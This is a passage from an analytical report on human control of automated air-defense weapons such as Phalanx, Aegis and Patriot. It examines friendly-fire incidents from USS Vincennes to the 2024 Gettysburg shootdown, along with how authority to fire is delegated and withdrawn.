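6. The computer assesses whether the target is still a threat. If not, the gun stops and the search resumes.

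In the fifth step, the gun corrects its aim by the angle of the miss. If the rounds pass 2 m to the left of a missile 1,000 m away, the gun shifts right by 2/1,000 of a radian. But the radar can measure the miss only after the rounds arrive, about a second after they left the barrel. A missile at 300 m/s takes 3.3 seconds to fly from 1,500 m to 500 m, which leaves time for some correction. At 900 m/s it takes 1.1 seconds, so the first burst has to be nearly right.

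Phalanx's threat test does not include identification friend or foe (IFF), so the gun cannot recognize a friendly aircraft that flies toward the ship at a speed that meets the test. The crew has to protect the aircraft through the gun's settings. In standby, the gun has power but does not look for targets. In manual mode, it finds and tracks them, but a person must fire. In automatic mode, it fires by itself. A separate hold-fire control stops the gun from firing without changing the mode. The crew can operate the weapon from a remote panel or from one near the mount.

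Some American ships connect Phalanx to a network called the Ship Self-Defense System. *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, also a training text, says the network combines data from the ship's sensors, including IFF, then either recommends a shot or fires automatically. This can add the identity check that the gun lacks, but it also means relying on more equipment.

*Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) examines 28 air-defense systems and argues that their operators have gone from controlling them to passively supervising them. It calls this control meaningless in some situations because the machines work too fast, and the task is too complex, for people to deliberate. This describes a sailor beside an automatic Phalanx well but the Aegis crew in Scharre's simulation poorly, because that crew wrote the system's rules and held its firing key.

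### USS Stark, 1987

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. Both hit, and 37 sailors died. The Iraqis apparently mistook the ship for an Iranian target.

The navy's investigation found that the crew had not set the Phalanx to fire automatically, and by most accounts it was in standby. The crew had been watching the jet for some time but did not expect an attack, since Iraq was fighting Iran and had left American warships alone. The Phalanx had not malfunctioned, but the crew had misjudged the danger and left it in the wrong setting.

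Automatic mode alone might not have saved the ship. The gun sat near the stern, and the superstructure reportedly blocked its view toward the incoming missiles, so the crew might also have had to turn the ship. But a crew that believed it was under attack would have set the gun to automatic, turned the ship and launched decoys.

Captains in the Gulf in the 1980s had clear reasons to leave such a gun off. Airliners crossed the Gulf all day, helicopters flew close to warships, and Phalanx could not use IFF to tell any of them from an enemy. After the attack on the Stark, the United States revised its rules of engagement to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at first. Defense Department investigators later listed the thought of the Stark among the pressures on the captain of the Vincennes.

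### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off from Bandar Abbas. The flight was 27 minutes behind schedule, and military jets also used the airport. The Vincennes shot it down with two missiles about seven minutes after the ship's radar first detected it, killing all 290 people aboard.

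The ship's computers had recorded the engagement on tape, so investigators could compare the data with what the crew said:

| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| IFF | Only Mode III, which civilian and military aircraft both use | Also Mode II, a military mode, with a code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, to 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
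| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| Route | Inside its airway, 3 to 4 miles from the center | Leaving the airway to attack |

The crew first misidentified the airliner as an F-14. An operator had pointed a separate IFF display at the airport and did not move its range setting as the airliner flew on, so he may have picked up a military aircraft still on the ground. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* adds that a sailor checked the flight schedule and found no match, partly because the room was dark, the time zones differed and the flight was late. One crew member jumped up and suggested the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and Captain Will Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

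The altitude error is harder to explain. In the last minute or so, a petty officer kept calling out that the aircraft was descending, though the console in front of him should have shown it climbing. The officer advising Rogers on the air threat passed this on without looking at his own console. He later said he had "no reason to doubt" the men he worked with.

Rogers held his fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles, then decided to shoot when it was about 10 miles away. An operator checked the order, a sailor pressed the button that authorized firing, and Rogers turned the key. He had known of the possible threat for about three minutes and forty seconds. That is a short time for a captain who is also fighting a gun battle, but much longer than the few seconds that Auto-Special is meant for. The released report has nothing under its heading for combat systems doctrine, so it is not public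 which rules were active, but the human steps before the launch are on record. The ship's one working Phalanx was in automatic mode with hold-fire on and played no part.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's information. Crowe did not think the errors were decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would still have looked like a threat. Events aboard USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, cast doubt on his view. Men there judged the aircraft to be an airliner, and their captain decided it was not a threat. However, the Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying toward it.

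The military was lenient with its own people. Fogarty found no negligence, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci withdrew the only letter of censure, which had gone to the air-threat officer. The first public account was badly wrong. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially described the plane as diving and outside its normal corridor.

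The design of the displays was a factor, along with human error. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, and no display indicated whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. For *Machine Failing*, Ding interviewed Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s at RCA, which built Aegis. His managers objected that space was limited, operators might get too much information, and the radar measured height imprecisely. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended that the navy study adding one.

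Ding also discusses a possible mix-up of track numbers. Aegis first listed the airliner as track 4474, then matched it to a number from the Sides, 4131. The old number went to a distant American naval aircraft that was approaching a carrier to land. Anyone who asked for 4474 would then have seen the wrong plane. The Defense Department's timeline partly supports this. About two minutes before launch, an operator called up 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away at 448 knots, close to the speed the crew later reported for the airliner. But its altitude was 11,900 feet, well above the 7,800 that several men remembered, so the mix-up may explain only part of the error.

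If so, the machine contributed by renumbering a track without a clear warning, even though its data on the airliner was correct. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for overseeing newer weapons are largely fixed once a military fields them.

Scharre suggests that more automation might have helped, since well-written doctrine should not have let Aegis fire on an airliner in an airway with its transponder on. Under the rule in the example above, Aegis would not have fired on flight 655. But if the captain had written, "Fire at any approaching aircraft that the system lists as an F-14," Aegis would have fired, perhaps sooner than Rogers did, because an operator had already labeled the track an F-14. An automatic rule protects against a crew's mistake only if it uses data the crew has not altered.

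### Three accidents with Phalanx

On 10 October 1989 the amphibious cargo ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone off the American east coast. The gun hit the drone, then fired at it again as it fell toward the sea. Some of the rounds struck the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer. The machine's kill assessment was wrong, because it classed the falling wreck as a live threat. People had also let the gun fire with another ship in line behind the target. Phalanx assesses only the object it is tracking, not what lies beyond it.

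The second accident happened in combat, on 25 February 1991. Iraqi forces fired Silkworm anti-ship missiles toward the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that confuses missile radars. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett was in automatic mode, locked on to the chaff and fired a burst. Four rounds hit the Missouri, two to three miles away, but hurt no one. The British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down the one Silkworm that came close. Automatic mode was reasonable with missiles in the air, but the Jarrett's crew could have kept the gun from firing toward the Missouri.

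In the third case, a person gave the order to fire. On 4 June 1996, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri during an exercise in the Pacific. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead of the target and shot it down. Both crew members ejected and survived. Investigators concluded that the ship's gunnery officer had ordered firing before the A-6 had left the area the gun could engage. The gun could not use IFF to tell the plane from the target, so the plane's safety depended on the officer's timing.

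A hold-fire control would not have helped much in any of these accidents once the gun began to shoot. If a sailor takes two seconds to react and press it, the gun fires 100 to 150 rounds first. The control is useful before firing starts, when someone notices a friendly ship or aircraft in the way.

Navies have not published how many hours their guns spent in automatic mode, so three accidents in seven years do not establish a failure rate. Two of the three happened in exercises, where crews switched the guns on to practice and friendly forces were deliberately close by.

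### The Red Sea since 2023

On 19 October 2023 the destroyer USS Carney shot down missiles and drones that the Houthis had launched from Yemen, and American ships fought off such attacks repeatedly over the following months. In January 2025 the navy said its surface ships had fired about 200 of their larger Standard missiles, some 20 other interceptors and 160 shells from their main guns. By the time the United States and the Houthis agreed to stop attacking each other that May, the navy had reported no hits on American warships.

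The closest call publicly known came on 30 January 2024, when a cruise missile got within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. American officials confirmed that the ship had used the gun, but did not say which mode it was in or why the ship's longer-range weapons had not stopped the missile earlier. The gun seems much more likely to have been in automatic mode, although a sailor already watching the missile and ready to fire could perhaps have done so in the roughly five seconds left.

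Even less is public about how crews used Aegis. The captain of USS Mason, who had 9 to 15 seconds, described the decision as his own. The times from Scharre's simulation suggest that a trained crew could respond that quickly in Semi-Auto, and perhaps in manual if it had already prepared the shot. Other ships may have used Auto-Special against cruise missiles, or activated it and never needed it. The navy has not said whether they did, so we cannot tell from the Red Sea record how well automatic Aegis rules work in combat. The record does suggest that human approval is fast enough against many real attacks, though most Houthi weapons were slower and arrived in smaller numbers than those China could send against a fleet.

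The known mistakes in that campaign involved identification. In February 2024, ten months before the Gettysburg shot down a U.S. Navy fighter, the German frigate Hessen fired two missiles at a drone that gave no IFF reply and that no ally claimed when the crew asked. The drone was an American Reaper, and it survived because both missiles failed.

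## What went wrong when Patriot was left in automatic mode?

An Aegis captain can write a narrow rule for one kind of missile and leave every other target to people. Patriot, the US Army's main land-based defense against aircraft and missiles, gave its crews a cruder choice between semi-automatic mode, in which a person had to approve each shot, and automatic mode, which required no approval. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot on and off for more than 35 years, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode was mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence what it engaged.

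A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a van where two soldiers sit at the screens. Several batteries report to a battalion command center. Someone who notices a mistake after launch can still abort the missile if there is time.

### Logic from a nuclear war

An engineer at Patriot's main contractor once told Hawley that the company had adapted the automatic mode's firing logic from Safeguard, an antimissile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Once a person gave the go-ahead, Safeguard's computer would have run most of the battle without further human input. This was reasonable for a system meant to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where wasting an interceptor would have done far less harm than letting a warhead through.

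Patriot works lower down, in airspace that friendly aircraft also use. Hawley's early studies suggested that its automatic logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it instructed crews in its guidance not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed in the system because it already existed and might be useful in some Cold War battles.

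The guidance gave way gradually. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. The Army was delighted with the results, though it is doubtful that they justified this. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews a long public dispute over how many Scuds Patriot stopped. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the military and the manufacturer, Raytheon, claimed success rates of up to 80 percent, while congressional auditors later credited Patriot with no more than four of 47 Scuds. Hawley also heard of close calls with friendly aircraft in 1991, though Patriot shot none down.

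The Army then kept the automatic mode but assigned less experienced soldiers to supervise it and gave them less training. Tests kept showing that Patriot sometimes mislabeled the objects it tracked. Hawley (2007) found in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the developers had counted on operators to catch these errors but never tested whether they could. Information about the errors did not reach the training courses, and crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

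### Nine missiles and two aircraft

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's job was to stop ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US secretary of defense, Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft. It could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals. The coalition deployed up to 40 American fire units, each roughly a battery, and 22 from four allied countries.

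Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight successes and a probable ninth, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier to hit. But Patriot still had to cover large areas and hit the missiles high up in case they carried chemical warheads. The board judged Patriot's missile defense "a substantial success", which seems fair given these numbers.

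Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot shot down two of these aircraft, killing three men.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado, the second of a pair, was descending through about 18,000 feet toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, got no reply and fired in self-defense. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

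The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists several causes:

- Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. A Tornado starting its descent fitted them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had checked the IFF before the flight and found it working.
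- The battery could query the encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the simpler code that all coalition aircraft also used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, so the crew knew little about what else was flying.
- The planners who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not allowed for the areas that Patriot batteries could fire into.

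The missing code may have mattered less than the other causes, because a transponder without power would not have answered any query.

Robert Riggs, a Texas television reporter who had traveled with another Patriot battery, writes in *Blue On Blue* (2004) that the first accounts to reach that battery blamed the dead airmen, who, according to news reports, had failed to switch on their IFF. The British investigators concluded that the navigator had not turned the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American investigation cleared the Patriot crew, finding that they had followed the rules and had not been negligent.

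It is unclear how long the crew had to decide. The British investigators put it at about a minute, and Hawley at under 10 seconds. They may have been timing different things, such as the whole encounter and the final decision. The difference matters because a crew with a minute could have spent some of it waiting. The Ministry of Defence thought that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

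In the British account, the crew launched the missile, so Patriot does not appear to have fired on its own. But the crew had little to go on except the computer's label and the silent transponder, and they had been trained to believe the label. Leaving the decision to fire to them therefore gave the Tornado hardly more protection than the automatic mode would have.

According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, a Patriot crew left their system on automatic on 24 March so that they could take cover, and its radar then misidentified an American F-16 as an enemy. The F-16's pilot, thinking an enemy battery had targeted him, fired a missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody. It is not clear why Patriot did not fire first, though its launchers may already have been on standby.

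### The standby launchers

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before any more launches. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but their launchers went to standby, and no missile could leave until someone returned a launcher to ready. The two settings combined like this:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Patriot fires only if a person approves |
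| Automatic mode | No launch | Patriot fires unless a person stops it |

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. The first three steps below come from the official findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and the last two come from Hawley.

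1. A Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the command center.
2. The center also labeled the track a missile.
3. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the supposed missile and concluded that it was the target.
4. The officer directing the battle at the command center ordered the launchers to ready.
5. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so Patriot fired.

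Two interceptors flew toward White's jet near Karbala. He tried to evade them, but within about 10 seconds they destroyed the aircraft and killed him.

According to Hawley, the officer at the command center only wanted to get ready to fire, and either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. In The Washington Post's summary, the center ordered the launch of two missiles. But the official wording quoted by NBC News is that the center ordered the battery "to launch status", in violation of proper procedures, which fits Hawley's account better. Riggs's unnamed sources had also described an order to bring the launchers up, followed by an automated launch, ten months before the official findings came out.

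If Hawley is right, the safeguard failed because the order "ready" had two meanings. It let the crew choose whether to fire in semi-automatic mode, but amounted to an order to fire in automatic mode. The Aegis firing key has a similar double meaning, but the officer who turns it is on the same ship as the people who activated the rules. With Patriot, one person controlled the launchers' status from the command center, while the firing mode was set in a van elsewhere. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic before readying the launchers would have meant that a person still had to approve the shot.

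### What the radars saw

Investigators disagree about what was on the screens. The official findings treat the track as White's aircraft, mislabeled as a missile. Hawley says the track was false, produced by electromagnetic interference. The interceptor carried its own seeker for the last part of the flight, and in Hawley's account the seeker found the F/A-18 instead. In that case a working transponder might not have saved White, because the crew had no reason to query an aircraft they were not aiming at. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests that such tracks can arise when two similar radars follow the same target and create a false missile between them. Nobody is likely to settle the disagreement, because according to Riggs none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

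The crews at the command center and the two batteries made one another more confident that they were seeing a real missile. Suppose a battery shows a false missile one time in 100. If a second battery's errors have unrelated causes, both will show one together only one time in 10,000, so agreement is strong evidence of a real missile. But if the same interference causes both errors, or the two radars disturb each other, the second sighting adds almost no evidence. The soldiers seem to have treated the sightings as independent, and they had no easy way to know otherwise.

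Checking the target's speed might have helped. Riggs writes that pressing one more tab would have shown whether it was moving as fast as a missile or an aircraft, but Patriot fired before anyone could look at the data. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen also began showing an aircraft, White's wingman, as a ballistic missile. The officers there had orders to launch, but they had more time and waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman returned to the carrier.

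A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, and an internal Army report criticized the failure to tell the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. Riggs was in a command post in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee threw open the door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly brought down a Navy F/A-18. White's father said nobody had warned Navy and Air Force pilots that Patriot was showing friendly aircraft as missiles.

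An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer at the command center for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this unjust because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. Central Command decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### How rare does a false alarm have to be?

A false missile track can be very rare and still make up a large share of the alarms, because friendly flights vastly outnumbered enemy missiles. If there are N friendly sorties, each with a probability q of producing a false missile track, and M real missiles, then

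share of alarms that are false = Nq / (Nq + M)

The table uses the 41,000 sorties of 2003 and three invented values of q. The last column replaces Iraq's nine missiles with 205, the number of ballistic missiles that the United Arab Emirates detected in a week of Iranian attacks in 2026, according to The National (2026).

| Sorties that produce a false track | Expected false tracks | False share with 9 real missiles | False share with 205 real missiles |
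|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 4% | 0.2% |

If Patriot had produced one false track in every 10,000 sorties, a rate that would look excellent in most tests, nearly a third of its alarms in 2003 would have been false. To cut that share to 1 percent, it would have needed fewer than one false track in about 450,000 sorties. A test program with a few hundred flights would be too small to distinguish these rates.

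In the last column, almost every alarm is real, which helps explain why the automatic mode appeals to people who expect a mass attack. A heavier attack makes the mode more worthwhile, but the expected number of false tracks is the same in both columns. At the middle rate, a crew that fires on every alarm puts about four friendly aircraft at risk, however many enemy missiles there are.

The real rate in 2003 is unknown. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in 20,000, but Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were 300, 97 percent of the missile tracks were false. Very few led to a launch. Patriot may have classified some as no threat to the areas it was defending, and soldiers evidently dismissed others.

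### What the investigators blamed

The Defense Science Board found three shortfalls. One was the encrypted identification-friend-or-foe (IFF) system, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. With some 60 fire units and 41,000 flights, Patriot radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure would eventually happen. The board also wanted added protection, such as corridors for returning aircraft.

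It was just as critical of how air-defense systems shared information. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and Aegis ships lacked the links and software to exchange their tracks and match them up, though people assumed they could. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", as the crew that shot down the Tornado plainly was. In the F/A-18 case, however, the batteries were in touch with their command center, and that contact helped a mistake to spread. A better network would have helped White only if it had brought in different evidence, such as his flight plan or a track from another kind of radar.

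Finally, the board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired only nine missiles, and friendly aircraft made more than 4,000 flights for each one. It recommended giving operators more control over the battery, which would require new software, displays and training.

Hawley doubts that giving operators more control is enough. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, whatever mode it is in. Operators must stay alert through long stretches when nothing happens, then understand a confusing situation within seconds. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A soldier who has only practiced set drills cannot judge whether the computer is wrong, and so agrees with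 it. The Army's own board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

The Tornado case supports Hawley well, since the crew fired at what the computer showed them. But the battery that spared White's wingman belonged to the same army and presumably had much the same training. The battery that shot down White also held its fire the next day, according to Riggs's sources, when it lost contact with the command center while its screen showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. It had authority to fire in that situation, but its officers no longer trusted the system. The tracks were probably friendly aircraft.

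These crews had not suddenly become experts, but they had a reason to doubt the screen and, in the wingman's case, time to check it. Warning every battery about the false tracks seen in Jordan might therefore have helped long before the Army could rewrite its courses. But a crew that doubts every track may let a real missile through. Hawley recognizes this danger and supports near-autonomous operation against large salvos, which could overwhelm operators who trust the machine too little.

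### The Air Force withdraws permission

Patriot units operated under Air Force control. After White's death, the Air Force barred them from firing, even in self-defense, unless its controller specifically authorized the shot.

The new rule dealt with both kinds of mistake because it made no exception for self-defense or ballistic missiles. The crew that shot down the Tornado had fired in self-defense, and White's jet had appeared as a ballistic missile, so either exception would have left one of those errors possible. An Air Force controller was also more likely to know which friendly aircraft were in the area.

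But Patriot was in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles, which often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask permission. Hawley writes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot did not fire again in that war, and "luckily" no more ballistic missiles came. The coalition could not have known that none would come. Prewar intelligence briefings had predicted heavy missile attacks with chemical warheads around Karbala, close to where White died. No one died because of the decision, but for the rest of the campaign it left troops with much less protection against the attack their commanders feared most.

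In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Air Force still held engagement authority for every Patriot shot. The Joint Chiefs' manual from the same year lets commanders delegate that authority to the batteries for ballistic missiles, but those in charge of Patriot apparently chose not to.

### After 2003

The Army's first advice was to stop using the automatic mode. By July 2003, a briefing from its lessons-learned center had recommended running the systems manually and making every effort to avoid batteries operating on their own. It also noted that 12 years of focusing on ballistic missiles had "atrophied" some of the skills operators needed to track everything else in the sky.

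New software followed, along with a larger battalion-level team called a Fire Coordination Center, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. The plan was to move the decision to fire out of the two-person van. But in the 2006 trial of the new software, Hawley saw the old errors return. Patriot lost tracks or matched them wrongly, connections dropped, and crews again shot down simulated friendly aircraft far too often. The unit had finished its training without reaching the required standard. The request to release the software to the Army mostly omitted these human problems. Program managers must answer for hardware faults found in tests, but the evaluators had no power to make the Army's training commands fix training faults.

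By 2017 the Army had added more oversight of firing decisions and accepted that Patriot could be wrong. Trainees practiced on cases like those of 2003 and learned to question the system's labels. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became highly skilled at this one. Similar mistakes still occurred when a test departed from its script.

The 2026 war with Iran put far more strain on Patriot than the 2003 campaign, in which the United States fired 22 Patriot missiles. According to the Kyiv Post, the United States and its allies fired more than 800 in the first four days of the war with Iran. In The War Zone's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran's Barrages*, the former officer says he was not surprised that some weapons got through, given how many Iran had. The Emirates destroyed 190 of the 205 ballistic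 missiles detected that week, though Patriot was only one of several layers in their defenses.

Crews may also have gone back to leaving Patriot in automatic mode, as they did before the F-16 incident in 2003. The Kyiv Post cites analysts who suggest that Patriot crews in the Gulf often switch to automatic mode and take cover, while Ukrainian crews stay at their posts and control each engagement by hand. The evidence is thin, because the analysts are unnamed and their claim is general. *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain* (Lewis, Duitsman and Lair, 2026) concludes that an interceptor probably fired by an American crew caused most of the damage when it exploded low over a residential area on 9 March. It does not establish which mode the battery was in.

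## Can authority to fire be taken back in time?

Patriot crews had already killed three men when the Air Force barred them from firing in 2003. To save the next aircraft, someone has to withdraw authority to fire before the next shot or stop a missile already in flight.

### Six ways to end a permission

Revocation is any act or rule that ends predelegated authority. It takes at least six forms, and each depends on different things working at the time.

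| How the authority ends | What has to work | Missiles already in the air |
|---|---|---|
| The instructions return it to the superior once contact resumes | Communications, and a commander willing to give it back | Fly on |
| It expires at a set time | A clock | Fly on |
| A superior orders the unit to stop firing | Communications, and someone who knows the shot is wrong | Depends on the order |
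| The crew changes the mode, for example from automatic to semi-automatic | The controls, and a crew that knows which mode it is in | Usually fly on |
| The crew aborts a missile in flight | A link to the missile, a correct picture and enough flight time | Miss or self-destruct |
| A superior withdraws authority from a whole class of units | Communications, and some other defense to take over | Fly on |

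An expiry time is the most dependable of these, because nobody has to send a message or notice a mistake. American air defenders already use a mild form of it, in which a weapons control status applies only for a stated period. The right period is hard to choose. If a headquarters renews a battery's authority every 12 hours and the link fails at a random moment, the battery keeps its authority for another 6 hours on average. Renewing it every hour cuts that to 30 minutes, but any outage longer than an hour leaves the battery without permission to fire, perhaps in the middle of an attack.

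Even a one-hour permission to fire is far too long to prevent a second shot at the wrong aircraft. To prevent that, the permission would have to expire after each launch, which is nearly the same as requiring approval for every shot. The Aegis crew that turned its firing key back to red after one simulated launch did something similar.

A crew can leave automatic mode quickly, and a general suspicion that the radar is producing false targets is reason enough to do so, even if the crew doesn't know which tracks are wrong. But someone must then judge each target, and that person may be looking at the same false radar picture.

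### What "stop" means

American air-defense doctrine has several stop orders, and they treat missiles in flight differently:

- "Cease engagement" stops the firing sequence against one target. The unit may keep tracking it, and missiles already in flight may continue to the target.
- "Cease fire" tells a unit to stop shooting but keep tracking. Missiles in flight may again continue.
- "Hold fire" is an emergency order. The unit must stop shooting and, if technically possible, keep missiles already in flight from hitting.

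Navy crews also use "break engage" to drop an engagement. If a missile is heading for a friendly jet, an officer who calls "cease fire" has, strictly speaking, let the missile continue, though a good crew would probably understand what the officer wanted.

"Hold fire" is also easy to confuse with "weapons hold", which allows firing in self-defense and so may not stop a crew that thinks a missile is coming at its ship.

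### Before the next shot

A stop order prevents further harm only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to act < time to the next irreversible shot

with both sides measured from the same moment, such as the first mistaken launch. A shot becomes irreversible when nobody can call it back. For a shell, that is when it leaves the barrel. For a missile with an abort control, it is some point late in the flight, so the control can add most of the flight time to the right-hand side.

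Noticing the mistake is often the hardest part of stopping it, because the correction usually has to come from someone whose information differs from the crew's. An opinion piece in Defense Daily blames the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait on coalition forces fighting one battle from several unconnected air pictures. If that is right, someone with the power to stop the firing may not have been able to see that it was a mistake. The public accounts don't give the times of the shots, so we can't tell how long anyone had to intervene.

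### USS Gettysburg

The night of 21–22 December 2024 is much better documented. The Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one American F/A-18 Super Hornet over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another as both jets were returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman. The Navy released its investigation a year later with many passages blacked out.

The Gettysburg directed air and missile defense for the carrier's strike group under what the Navy calls command by negation. Its captain could fire on his own judgment unless the admiral in charge of the group, or the battle watch captain who stood in for the admiral, overruled him. For those two superiors, the arrangement worked much like a weapon in automatic mode, because a shot went ahead if they did nothing.

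In *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (2026), Dhruv Shukla, an Indian Air Force officer, reconstructs the sequence from the redacted report. In his account, two approaching tracks were detected at 23:23 GMT. At 23:24 the cruiser announced by radio that it was engaging one of them, and fired. It fired at the trailing aircraft about 40 seconds later. Air Force Times puts both shots slightly later, between 23:25 and 23:26.

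The first jet's crew saw the launch and thought the missile was meant for a drone, until it turned toward them. They ejected and survived. The second crew saw the explosion and then saw another missile leave the ship, so anyone who needed the explosion as proof of a mistake had only part of those roughly 40 seconds left to act.

The table uses invented figures to split the time into steps. In the right-hand column, the ship misses the first call and receives the second.

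| Step, in seconds after the first launch | Ship hears the first call | Ship hears the second call |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the target was friendly | 15 | 15 |
| Decide to stop the ship | 10 | 10 |
| Get the order through | 5 | 20 |
| Keep the next missile from launching | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 35 | 50 |

If the shots were 40 seconds apart, the first order arrives with 5 seconds to spare and the other is 10 seconds late. If they were a minute apart, both arrive in time. Investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Stopping it seems possible but hard for someone who learned of the mistake only after the first launch.

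The investigators had better support for their finding that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident altogether. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers and was descending through 2,000 feet at 300 knots to land. People on the carrier knew what it was before the cruiser fired.

### Almost five minutes

At 23:25, according to Air Force Times, the strike group's lawyer noticed that what the group had taken for a cruise missile was marked with the blue symbols of friendly aircraft. Then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes, the battle watch captain did not overrule the engagement or order the ship to break engage, hold fire or cease fire.

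At one missile every 40 to 60 seconds, the Gettysburg could have fired five to seven more in that time. The crew targeted a third Super Hornet but held fire, and the public accounts don't explain why. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire, which suggests that people other than the battle watch captain were trying to stop the firing. Since the battle watch captain had given no order, someone aboard probably had doubts or heard one of those calls.

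"Stop shooting at us" is hard to act on quickly because it doesn't identify the aircraft or the ship that is firing, and a listener who thinks a missile attack is under way has to work out both. The Navy's code word for possible friendly fire, "bittersweet", would at least have made the kind of problem clear to everyone on the circuit. Air Force Times writes that by the time commanders saw the danger, it was too late for that code word to prevent the shootdown.

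Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, describes an earlier warning in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its report. He says that at least one person on the carrier announced on the air-defense circuit that the jet was friendly, but that she was not persistent or forceful enough to get through. Eyer also asks why the admiral or the battle watch captain did not stop the engagement "with a word".

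It is unclear whether anyone stopped the second missile, which passed one or two plane lengths behind the jet and fell into the sea. Fox News reported that week that the Navy was checking whether the Gettysburg had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) later wrote that the missile deactivated before impact, without saying how. The pilot had lit the afterburners and was maneuvering hard, which alone may explain the miss. The case is therefore poor evidence that a crew can abort a missile under pressure.

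### Why the crew saw missiles

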